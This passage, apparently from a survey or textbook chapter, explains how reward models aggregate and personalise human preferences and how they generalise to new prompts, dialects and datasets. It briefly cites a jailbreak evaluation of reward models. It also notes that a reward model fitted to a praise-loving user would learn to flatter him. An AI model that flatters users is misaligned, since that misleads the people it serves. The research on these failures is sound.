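The reward model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule, which can rank another option above one that beats every other option head to head. Including the refusal changes the winner, even though it is nobody's first choice. Without the refusal, A would beat B by 60 to 40.

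Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people hold their preferences, which comparisons don't record. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 2 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 3 and 1. The averages are 6, 2.4 and 0.4, so A does the most good. If the larger group's values are instead 3, 2 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0, 10 and 1, the averages become 1.8, 5.2 and 0.4, and B does the most good. Nobody's ranking has changed, so the comparisons are identical and the reward model ranks B first both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

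The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20 per cent gain 20 units, including it adds 3.2 units of value per student on average. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

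The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but a dispute that affects some responses far more than others does not. Ignoring intensity also has an advantage. The Borda count depends on how each person ranks the responses, so a few people with extreme feelings can't outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

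One drawback is that annotators can gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who favour A claimed to prefer the refusal (C) to the cautious answer (B), B's average would fall to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50, and A would win with 60.

The theorem assumes that annotators compare randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a few separate candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related responses, and the model itself changes while developers are still collecting data. The Borda count therefore indicates what pooling tends to favour but won't predict a real reward model's scores exactly.

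### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the loss when an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

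where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1.2 and 0.4. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model gives $a$ an 87 per cent chance of winning. If both are 2, the chance falls to 61 per cent. The model can thus account for a split vote in two ways, by moving the means together or by widening the spread. A second version divides the scale into fixed values and predicts a probability for each.

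The spread is meant to capture disagreement, and unlike uncertainty from a lack of data, it should remain however many labels there are. To measure it across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in reward that the text of the response explains. A low value suggests that something outside the text affects people's choices.

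They tested this on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in which half of the labels record the more helpful response and half the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the criterion behind each label. The mean-and-spread version still detected the conflict between the two criteria, since its $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both together.

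They also used the spread to discourage harmful answers. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving), an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom 1 per cent of their predicted distributions reduced this to 20.3 per cent with the first version of the method and 13.4 per cent with the second. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. The experiment measured only how the reward models ranked responses, and did not train a policy on those rankings.

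That kind of pessimism suits cases where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but it can hurt a minority. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth −1 to most students and 20 to the rest, so its worst case is −1. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, so a pessimistic developer would leave it out, as the pooled reward model did. Developers also cannot tell from the spread who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with wide spreads, which would at least alert them to the grant.

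### Which groups lose accuracy

A reward model may predict one group's choices less accurately than another's, or it may give high scores to answers that express one group's opinions more than another's. Either can happen without the other. For example, a reward model could give high scores to answers that match a runner's political views and still wrongly predict which advice about her knee she would prefer.

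Much of the evidence on accuracy concerns dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Ryan and colleagues that preference training affected several global varieties of English unequally. It also cites the PRISM project's criticism of the assumption that feedback from dominant speech communities carries over to underrepresented regions. To isolate the reward model's role in these unequal effects, Mire, Aysola and colleagues studied African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada.

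They took 2,985 comparisons from RewardBench, removed those involving code, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and both responses in the remaining 1,843. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the higher score to the response that RewardBench marks as better. All 17 were less accurate on the translated text, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" and the reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score. After translation, it gave the higher score to the response "1234".

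Speakers of the dialect had checked the translation rules in earlier studies. For the spelling rules, they rated the text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some of the lost accuracy may come from awkward text that no one would write. The labels also came from the original English versions, so the test shows that rewording changed the models' rankings. It doesn't show that the models mispredict what speakers of the dialect would choose.

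Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each model gave to a text in African American Language and to its equivalent in mainstream English. With machine-translated text, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, often by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models did, and nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher. These pairs were mostly tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, so they are a poor test of how the models score chatbot answers. Still, the results suggest that the translation problem is serious, and that the low scores for African American Language were partly due to the machine translations.

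Human choices provide more direct evidence. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, found that reward models predicted the choices of one recruitment wave poorly when they had not trained on data from its members. But raw accuracy can also mislead, because some groups are harder to predict than others. In the example of short and long answers, even a perfect model could predict only 80 per cent of the first group's choices and 90 per cent of the second's. A fair comparison needs repeated judgements from each group to estimate how far the model's accuracy falls below the highest possible for that group. InstructGPT's test compared annotators whose judgements were used in training with held-out annotators, so it could not have found such a shortfall for any particular group.

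### Whose opinions score highly

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. She turned the scores into shares that add up to one and compared them with the shares of people in 60 demographic groups who had given each answer. She did the same with PRISM's participants. A result of 1 means the two distributions match exactly.

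How closely a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. Against all of PRISM's participants, the closest model scored 0.930 and the furthest 0.732. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not reliably correct the differences.

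The absolute figures are hard to interpret because a reward model that gives all the answers to a question similar scores produces nearly equal shares, which resemble the opinions of any evenly divided group. A good match may only mean that the model has no clear leaning. The order of the groups is more informative because every group is compared with the same scores, though groups with more divided opinions may still have an advantage. All seven models date from around 2023, and Yang did not test how well they predicted anyone's choice between two chatbot responses.

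*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B score the same response to two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic detail about the person asking, such as race or sex. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt described someone white or male.

This matters less than it sounds, because policy training compares responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies equally to every response has no effect. The more important result from the same study is that the reward model gave higher scores to content tailored to the person described in the prompt. That encourages a policy to answer otherwise identical questions differently for different people. Tailoring may be sensible for a question about medical risk, where sex can matter, but it is hard to justify in a job reference.

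### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can use what users say they want. The benchmark contains 1,097 test items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differ in style, such as how formal, technical or concise they are. Each response was then given a new prompt, written to make that response the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt comes in three wordings.

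The best of 24 reward models chose correctly among the four responses 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This model was Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model that Zhou and Li had asked to rank the responses. It put the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in only 16.34 per cent of cases. A much smaller dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was almost as accurate, at 49.16 per cent, and gave consistent rankings 57.95 per cent of the time, so a developer would probably do better with it.

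These results do not show that reward models fail half of all users. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, although people inspected a fifth of the items. No real group of users took part, and every text is in English. Some responses may also fit more than one prompt.

RMGAP measures whether a reward model can follow a stated preference, so even a reward model with a perfect score would not solve the problem of short and long answers, because the people in that example don't say which they prefer. The low scores matter mainly because adding a description of the user to the prompt is the simplest form of personalisation, and it cannot work well if the reward model often ignores the description.

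### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the larger group dominates. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(r),$$

where $L_g$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on group $g$'s comparisons. A related approach applies the same principle to the policy. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe one such framework from 2024, MaxMin-RLHF, as a way to train a single compromise policy.

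For the short and long answers, the pooled reward difference of 0.51 gives the first group a loss of 0.57 and the second a loss of 0.93. Group-robust training reduces the difference to zero, where both losses are 0.69. Moving the difference in either direction would make one group worse off. A policy that starts out equally likely to write either answer will therefore stay that way, and half the time each group will get the answer it prefers.

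The second group rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but the first falls from 80 to 50 and the overall average falls from 62.5 to 50. A developer may think that is fair, but it helps a quarter of users by making the rest much worse off. The method is more attractive when there is a third answer that both groups like, such as a two-line summary followed by the details. Ordinary training can fail to produce such an answer if the majority slightly prefers something else.

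The method is also sensitive to noise. If one group of annotators clicks at random, its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when all responses have the same score, and distinguishing good responses from bad ones increases it. Strictly applied, the objective would therefore make the reward model score all responses equally because of a group that expressed no preference. Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. With 50 comparisons, chance alone can easily shift a group's measured accuracy by 7 points, so the group with the lowest measured accuracy may not be the one the model serves worst.

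### Fitting a few weights to one person

Personalised reward models avoid the compromise by giving different people different scores. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that people judge responses by the same features but weight them differently:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot w_h = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,y)\,w_{h,i}.$$

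A language model computes $d$ features $\phi_i$ of a response, and person $h$'s reward for the response is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a personal weight $w_{h,i}$. Suppose $d = 2$ and the features happen to measure firmness and caution. Response A scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.8. An experienced runner with weights of 2 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 1.85 and B a reward of 1.00. A novice with weights of 0.5 and 2 gives A 0.65 and B 1.75.

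During training, the model learns the features together with each annotator's weights, using comparisons tagged with an anonymous annotator ID, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights to a few of that user's comparisons. This is an ordinary logistic regression with few parameters.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between a model's average loss in training and its loss across the whole population. As with estimates of an average taste, collecting more comparisons from the same annotators lowers the bound only so far, while adding annotators keeps lowering it. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person. This works well for estimating an average loss, but a developer who wants to learn each person's weights still needs several comparisons per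 annotator, because a single comparison gives very little information about those weights.

To test the method, they simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 61,000 training examples, and tested on 500 new users. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help, which suggests a model trained on pooled data does not learn the features that separate people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

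The invented users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of shared features and they never made mistakes. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used 8 or 10 published reward models as stand-ins for people. They held out one stand-in at a time and adapted the personalised model to it using 50 comparisons. The personalised model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. But they had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which left the cases where personalisation should help most.

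### Learning from examples without retraining

To predict a new person's next choice without fitting weights for them, Sun, Xu and Wei include a few of the person's past comparisons in the input to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the simple version they analyse, each past comparison counts as a vote, and it counts for more if its two responses differed in the same way as those in the new pair. A matrix fixed during training controls how the votes combine.

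They prove that for some people the predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples. To see why, suppose there is only one feature, the responses in each pair differ by one unit of it, and a person's weight on it is $\theta$. Over many comparisons, the average vote approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4, so quadrupling the weight only about doubles the average. A fixed multiplier that recovers the weight of 1 correctly will estimate the weight of 4 as 2.1. It therefore predicts that the person with the larger weight will choose the favoured response 89 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 98. With several features, the weights can be distorted by different amounts, which can also put two responses in the wrong order.

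Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone are "fundamentally insufficient" for adapting to new people in this way, but their proof covers only a single simplified transformer layer. The limitation comes from the fixed matrix. The comparisons contain enough information, because under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a person chooses one option over another shows how strongly they prefer it. Given enough data, logistic regression, which Barreto and colleagues use, would recover both people's weights.

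They solve this by adding response times. They assume that people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so that strong preferences produce fast choices. Under this assumption, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly proportional to the difference in reward, so a fixed matrix can handle any weight. The table gives the accuracy of their predictions.

| Test | Similar people, choices only | New kind of person, choices only | Similar people, with times | New kind of person, with times |
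|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, simplified transformer | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated people, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The large gains come from simulated people whose response times followed the assumed rule exactly. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, the gain for a new kind of person was about 7 points with 16 examples and 2 points with four. Response times may be less useful for chatbots, because reading two long responses takes time whether or not the reader has a strong preference. *ResponseRank* found them a poor guide to the strength of preference in one chatbot dataset.

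### When personal data runs short

Fitting a reward to a few comparisons from one person could bring back the overfitting that pooling was supposed to reduce. With 32 features and ten comparisons, some set of weights will nearly always fit all ten labels, whatever they are. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, as it did for the single label on option 3 in Zhu and colleagues' example. People also make mistakes when labelling. If someone mislabels 20 per cent of comparisons, a set of ten will contain at least one mistake 89 per cent of the time.

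Barreto and colleagues' results support part of this objection. Networks that could adapt more to each person did poorly with ten comparisons, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. The model with shared features did better because other people's data had already determined most of it. A developer can restrict it further by penalising weights that move far from the population average, so that a new user's reward model starts as the pooled one and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates.

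When people fall into a few known groups, a few choices can show which group a new user probably belongs to. In the opening example, a new user has a 25 per cent chance of belonging to the group that likes long answers. If she picks a long answer once, the chance rises to 60 per cent. After two such choices it is 87 per cent, and after three it is 97. This works only if the groups are real and the developer has found them. Someone with a taste that no annotator shared would be put in the wrong group, and the estimated probability of belonging to it would rise with more choices.

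Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a reward model that treats everyone alike often needs fewer comparisons than a personalised one to reach the same accuracy, because separate weights for each person add flexibility without any benefit. This is a statistical reason to keep one standard for whether a sum is correct.

On other questions people do disagree, and there are still reasons not to give each of them what they prefer. A reward model fitted to someone who enjoys praise will learn to flatter him. One fitted to the experienced runner may learn that she likes firm plans and carry this over to her question about chest pain. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. But if each user's comparisons also set the weight on those features, a user who dislikes warnings can push the weight on safety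 to zero or below. One solution is to fix that part of the reward for everyone:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot w_h + c\,s(x,y),$$

where $s$ scores the response against the shared standard and $c$ is the same for all users. The developer still has to decide what $s$ should reward. If $s$ comes from pooled comparisons, the majority's view of what is safe becomes the rule for everyone, including people with good reason to see the risks differently.

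## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts, responses and languages

Even when a developer has settled whose preferences a reward model should follow, the model will have to score material unlike its training comparisons. Its generalisation gap is the accuracy it loses there:

$$G = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{source}}(r) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(r).$$

The source is the kind of data the reward model $r$ was trained on, and the target is the kind it will score in use. Accuracy on each is the share of held-out comparisons in which $r$ gives the preferred response the higher score.

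Suppose a reward model is trained on English questions from runners, with answers from one chatbot and labels for helpfulness. The prompts shift if users start asking about their tax returns. The responses shift if a different chatbot answers the same running questions in a longer, more formal style. The language shifts if a runner asks about her knee in Spanish. The labelling task shifts if the developer wants the safer answer instead of the more helpful one. The annotators can also change, so some tests use people whose labels were left out of training. Policy training also shifts the responses.

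A new labelling task differs from the other shifts because it can change the right answer. If B is the better reply to the runner in English, a faithful translation of B should still be better in Spanish, so a reward model that prefers A in Spanish has made a mistake. But A may be more helpful and B safer, so lower accuracy on a new labelling task may only mean that the two tasks have different right answers.

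The accuracy gap can also be misleading if the responses being compared are closer in quality in the target data than in the source data, because accuracy would then fall even for an excellent reward model. A fairer benchmark is a second reward model trained directly on the target data.

### What each test split can detect

The usual test sets aside some comparisons at random. This can leak information when several comparisons share a response, as a small example shows.

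Suppose one annotator ranks four responses to each of ten prompts without mistakes, which gives 60 pairwise comparisons. A developer sets aside one comparison per prompt at random and trains a reward model on the other 50. This reward model only stores a score for each of the 40 responses, without processing any text, and adjusts the scores to fit the training comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has four responses, a, b, c and d, ranked from best to worst, and one pair is held out for testing. If that pair is a and c, the training data still contains a beating b and b beating c, so the stored scores put a above c. The same reasoning works for b and d, and for a and d. If the two responses are next to each other in the ranking, as a and b are, the other comparisons don't show which is better, and the model is right half the time. Three of the six possible pairs are like this, so the model averages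 75 per cent without learning what makes an answer good. With nine ranked responses per prompt, the most that InstructGPT's annotators received, it would average 89 per cent. Holding out whole prompts lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested separately how reward models handle unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. They trained the reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models, and generated new responses with four other language models. The four test sets paired the training prompts with the original 17 models, new prompts with the original models, the training prompts with the new models, and new prompts with the new models. ArmoRM, a published reward model, supplied the preferences treated as true throughout, so the labelling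 task stayed the same.

| Held out of training | Failures the test can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Memorised labels on single pairs | Memorised prompts and responses |
| Whole prompts | Memorised prompts and responses, rules that fit only the training topics | Reliance on the style of particular chatbots |
| Responses from new models | Reliance on those styles | Rules that fit only the training prompts |
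| New prompts and new models together | Failures from either cause or their combination | Dependence on the original labelling task |
| A different dataset | Any of the above, plus a change of labelling task | Which of these caused the failure |

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models learned a rule from PRISM about which chatbots usually win, and the split by response model would expose it. When accuracy rises on the training prompts but stalls or falls on the other test sets, the reward model is overfitting. Hong and colleagues call this overoptimisation, but no policy is involved yet.

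### Translated posts and scrambled summaries

In an early experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of posts. The post is the prompt and the summary is the response. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results.

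They also measured calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model gives its chosen response a probability of 0.8 in 100 comparisons, it should be right in about 80 of them. The expected calibration error sorts $n$ comparisons into ten bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

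Here $|B_m|$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$. If all 100 comparisons had a confidence of 0.8 and the model got only 60 right, the error would be 20 per cent.

| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

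Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, about three times as much as translating the posts did. Some of this drop may come from the translation software, which could have made the two summaries more alike or added mistakes to the better one.

To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Mild shifts are more dangerous because the model makes more errors without a matching drop in confidence. Translation was a mild shift, with roughly the same effect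 as changing 15 per cent of the words.

Replacing the posts with random words reduced accuracy surprisingly little. LeVine and colleagues concluded that reward models are fairly insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. But high accuracy under a prompt shift can be a warning sign, because a model that still picks the better summary when the post is gibberish is probably judging the summaries largely on their own. That would work when one summary is badly written, but fail when a fluent summary misreports the post.

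They also tried to detect unfamiliar comparisons from the scores alone, using an "energy" of $-\log(e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)})$. On a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect separation gets 100, the energy scored 73 at detecting translated summaries and 63 at detecting translated posts. Adding the same number to both scores changes the energy but not the Bradley-Terry loss. If A scored 1.2 and B scored 0.4, for example, adding 5 to both would move the energy from −1.57 to −6.57. Training therefore doesn't push the scores for different prompts to a common level, so an unusual energy need not mean that the comparison is unfamiliar.

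These results come from one small model and one summarisation dataset. Reward models have since become much larger, so the experimental design is more useful today than the exact figures.

### Margin and connectivity

Two datasets of the same size can differ widely in how well they prepare a reward model for a given target. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the difference to two quantities.

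The margin is the true difference in reward between two responses, $\Delta^* = r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly if its estimate of the margin is off by less than the margin itself. An error of 0.5 cannot reverse the ranking when the margin is 2, but it can when the margin is 0.3.

Connectivity measures how far the training comparisons constrain the scores that matter in the test. Take two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn. Connectivity compares how much they disagree on the training comparisons with how much they disagree on test responses, and takes the worst case:

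$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\big[f - g\big]}.$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the values $f$ gives the two responses in a training pair, and the variance is over responses to the same prompt. If two functions agree on every training comparison but disagree in the test, $\lambda$ is zero and no number of labels can distinguish them. This would happen if every training pair differed only in firmness, while the test pairs also differed in caution.

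The three-option example from Zhu and colleagues has poor connectivity. When each option has a separate score, comparing one pair a thousand times and the other once, instead of splitting the comparisons evenly between the two pairs, divides $\lambda$ by about 330.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}\Big].$$

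The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. In the second term, $C$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of comparisons rises. Doubling all the margins without changing anything else would improve the bound as much as quadrupling connectivity.

In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. Connectivity was low when the rejected responses in the data's pairs were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good.

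The bound assumes that some reward function fits the annotators' choices. When none does, a different mix of comparisons from the same annotators can produce a different reward, because Bradley-Terry training, as Pukdee and colleagues prove, finds the closest fit weighted by how often each pair appears. In the earlier case of flipped labels, for example, no set of scores fits all three pairs of A, B and C. If the data consists almost entirely of comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the model predicts that A will beat C 89 per cent of the time, although the labels would favour A only 79 per cent of the time.

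They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. They trained only a final scoring layer, keeping the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
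| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins. The explanation is reasonable, but four datasets are too few to test a theory with two factors. Anthropic's data also scores slightly lower than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having higher connectivity and larger margins, though the difference in scores is small enough to be chance.

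The experiment also departs from the theory. The table reports the margins the models learned, because the true ones are unknown, and the test labels came from another reward model. Connectivity depends on which responses people compared, not on which they chose, so two datasets with the same comparisons and opposite labels would have the same connectivity. A developer can use connectivity to check coverage but needs some target labels to find out whether the labelling task has changed.

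### Gains over a weak teacher, tested on other datasets

The same problem arises when a weaker model supplies the labels. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker one, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The training succeeds when the strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker one.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether such successes carry over to other data. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each, they trained a small reward model on half of the training comparisons with the original labels, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then tested both models on that dataset and on the other two in the same category.

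The plain student beat its teacher in 22 of the paper's 24 transfers to an unfamiliar dataset. Its average advantage was about 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets and 1.2 on familiar ones. Some gains disappeared on unfamiliar data, however. For example, a Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but was no better than its teacher on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

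The larger problem is how low both models' accuracy can fall. The table shows the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, with a comparison in the last row.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
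| Strong model trained on each test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student is barely better than guessing. Better labels help, but a strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels still does 11.7 points worse on Anthropic Helpful than one trained on that dataset itself.

Le and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar datasets, the student scored an average of 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the target data. Only 1.15 points of this gap come from using the weak teacher's labels. The other 5.22 remain even when the student is trained on the original labels, so most of the loss is an ordinary failure to transfer between datasets.

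Their remedy, called ANCHOR, assumes that the student starts with broadly useful representations of text and that training on one dataset distorts them. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda_{\text{anchor}} \sum_{y \in \{A,B\}} \frac{1}{d\,T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\| H_t(x,y) - H_t^{\text{frozen}}(x,y) \big\|^2.$$

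$L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. $H_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers in the model's last layer at the $t$-th token (a word or part of one) of a response with $T_y$ tokens. The weight $\lambda_{\text{anchor}}$ was 0.0001, and heavier penalties did worse because they kept the student from learning enough. The extra pass through the frozen copy added about 14 per cent to training time.

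Anchoring cut the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. It removed most of the gap caused by weak labels, leaving 0.23 points, but no method that only compensates for a weak teacher can reduce the other 5.22. The 6.7-point improvement on Anthropic Helpful in the table is one of the best results, and it comes from the setting in which Le and colleagues chose the penalty's weight. With Qwen models on the same transfer, anchoring lowered accuracy from 59.4 to 56.8 per cent, which was also below the teacher's accuracy.

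Simpler methods gave part of the benefit. For the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, stopping training early improved transfer to both UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful, but by less than anchoring did. Penalising changes in the model's weights, instead of its representations, gave better results than anchoring did on UltraFeedback but worse results on Anthropic Helpful.

The experiment cannot show which kind of shift makes the reward models perform worse, because prompts, responses and labelling rules all change at once, as they do whenever the test is a different dataset. The preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Human annotators simply picked the better response for Anthropic Helpful, but for HelpSteer3 they also rated how much better it was. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

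### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks test particular kinds of shift. RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, mainly tests whether a reward model can find a good answer to new prompts written by people. Each prompt usually comes with one good response and three bad ones. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and relevance. A separate part checks that the model does not strongly favour one of several equally correct answers.

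Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but some of the drop comes from the change in format. A model that ranks the good response above any given bad one 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, picks the good one from four only 73 per cent of the time. The difference between the two scores is therefore not a measure of the generalisation gap.

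*reWordBench* (2025) tests whether reward models are robust to rewording by transforming the inputs of existing benchmarks in ways that should leave the meaning, or at least the ranking, unchanged. Leading reward models were substantially less accurate on the transformed inputs, which suggests that part of their success on standard benchmarks came from overfitting to the form of the questions. Rewording tests need to be paired with accuracy tests, because a reward model that gives every response the same score would be unaffected by rewording but unable to rank responses.

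*reWordBench* also tests whether reward models become more robust when trained to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This training roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, and it also helped with transformations that were not paraphrases. It did not improve robustness on safety questions, probably because the training data, HelpSteer2, contained no explicit safety cases.

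M-RewardBench (2024) consists mostly of RewardBench comparisons translated into 23 languages, and reward models were less accurate on the translations than on the English originals. As in Mire and colleagues' dialect test, the labels come from the English versions, so the benchmark tests whether reward models reproduce the English rankings, not whether they match the preferences of people who speak those languages. Preferences may differ between cultures; for example, a refusal that seems polite in one may seem curt in another. RMGAP instead tests whether reward models follow a preference stated in the prompt.

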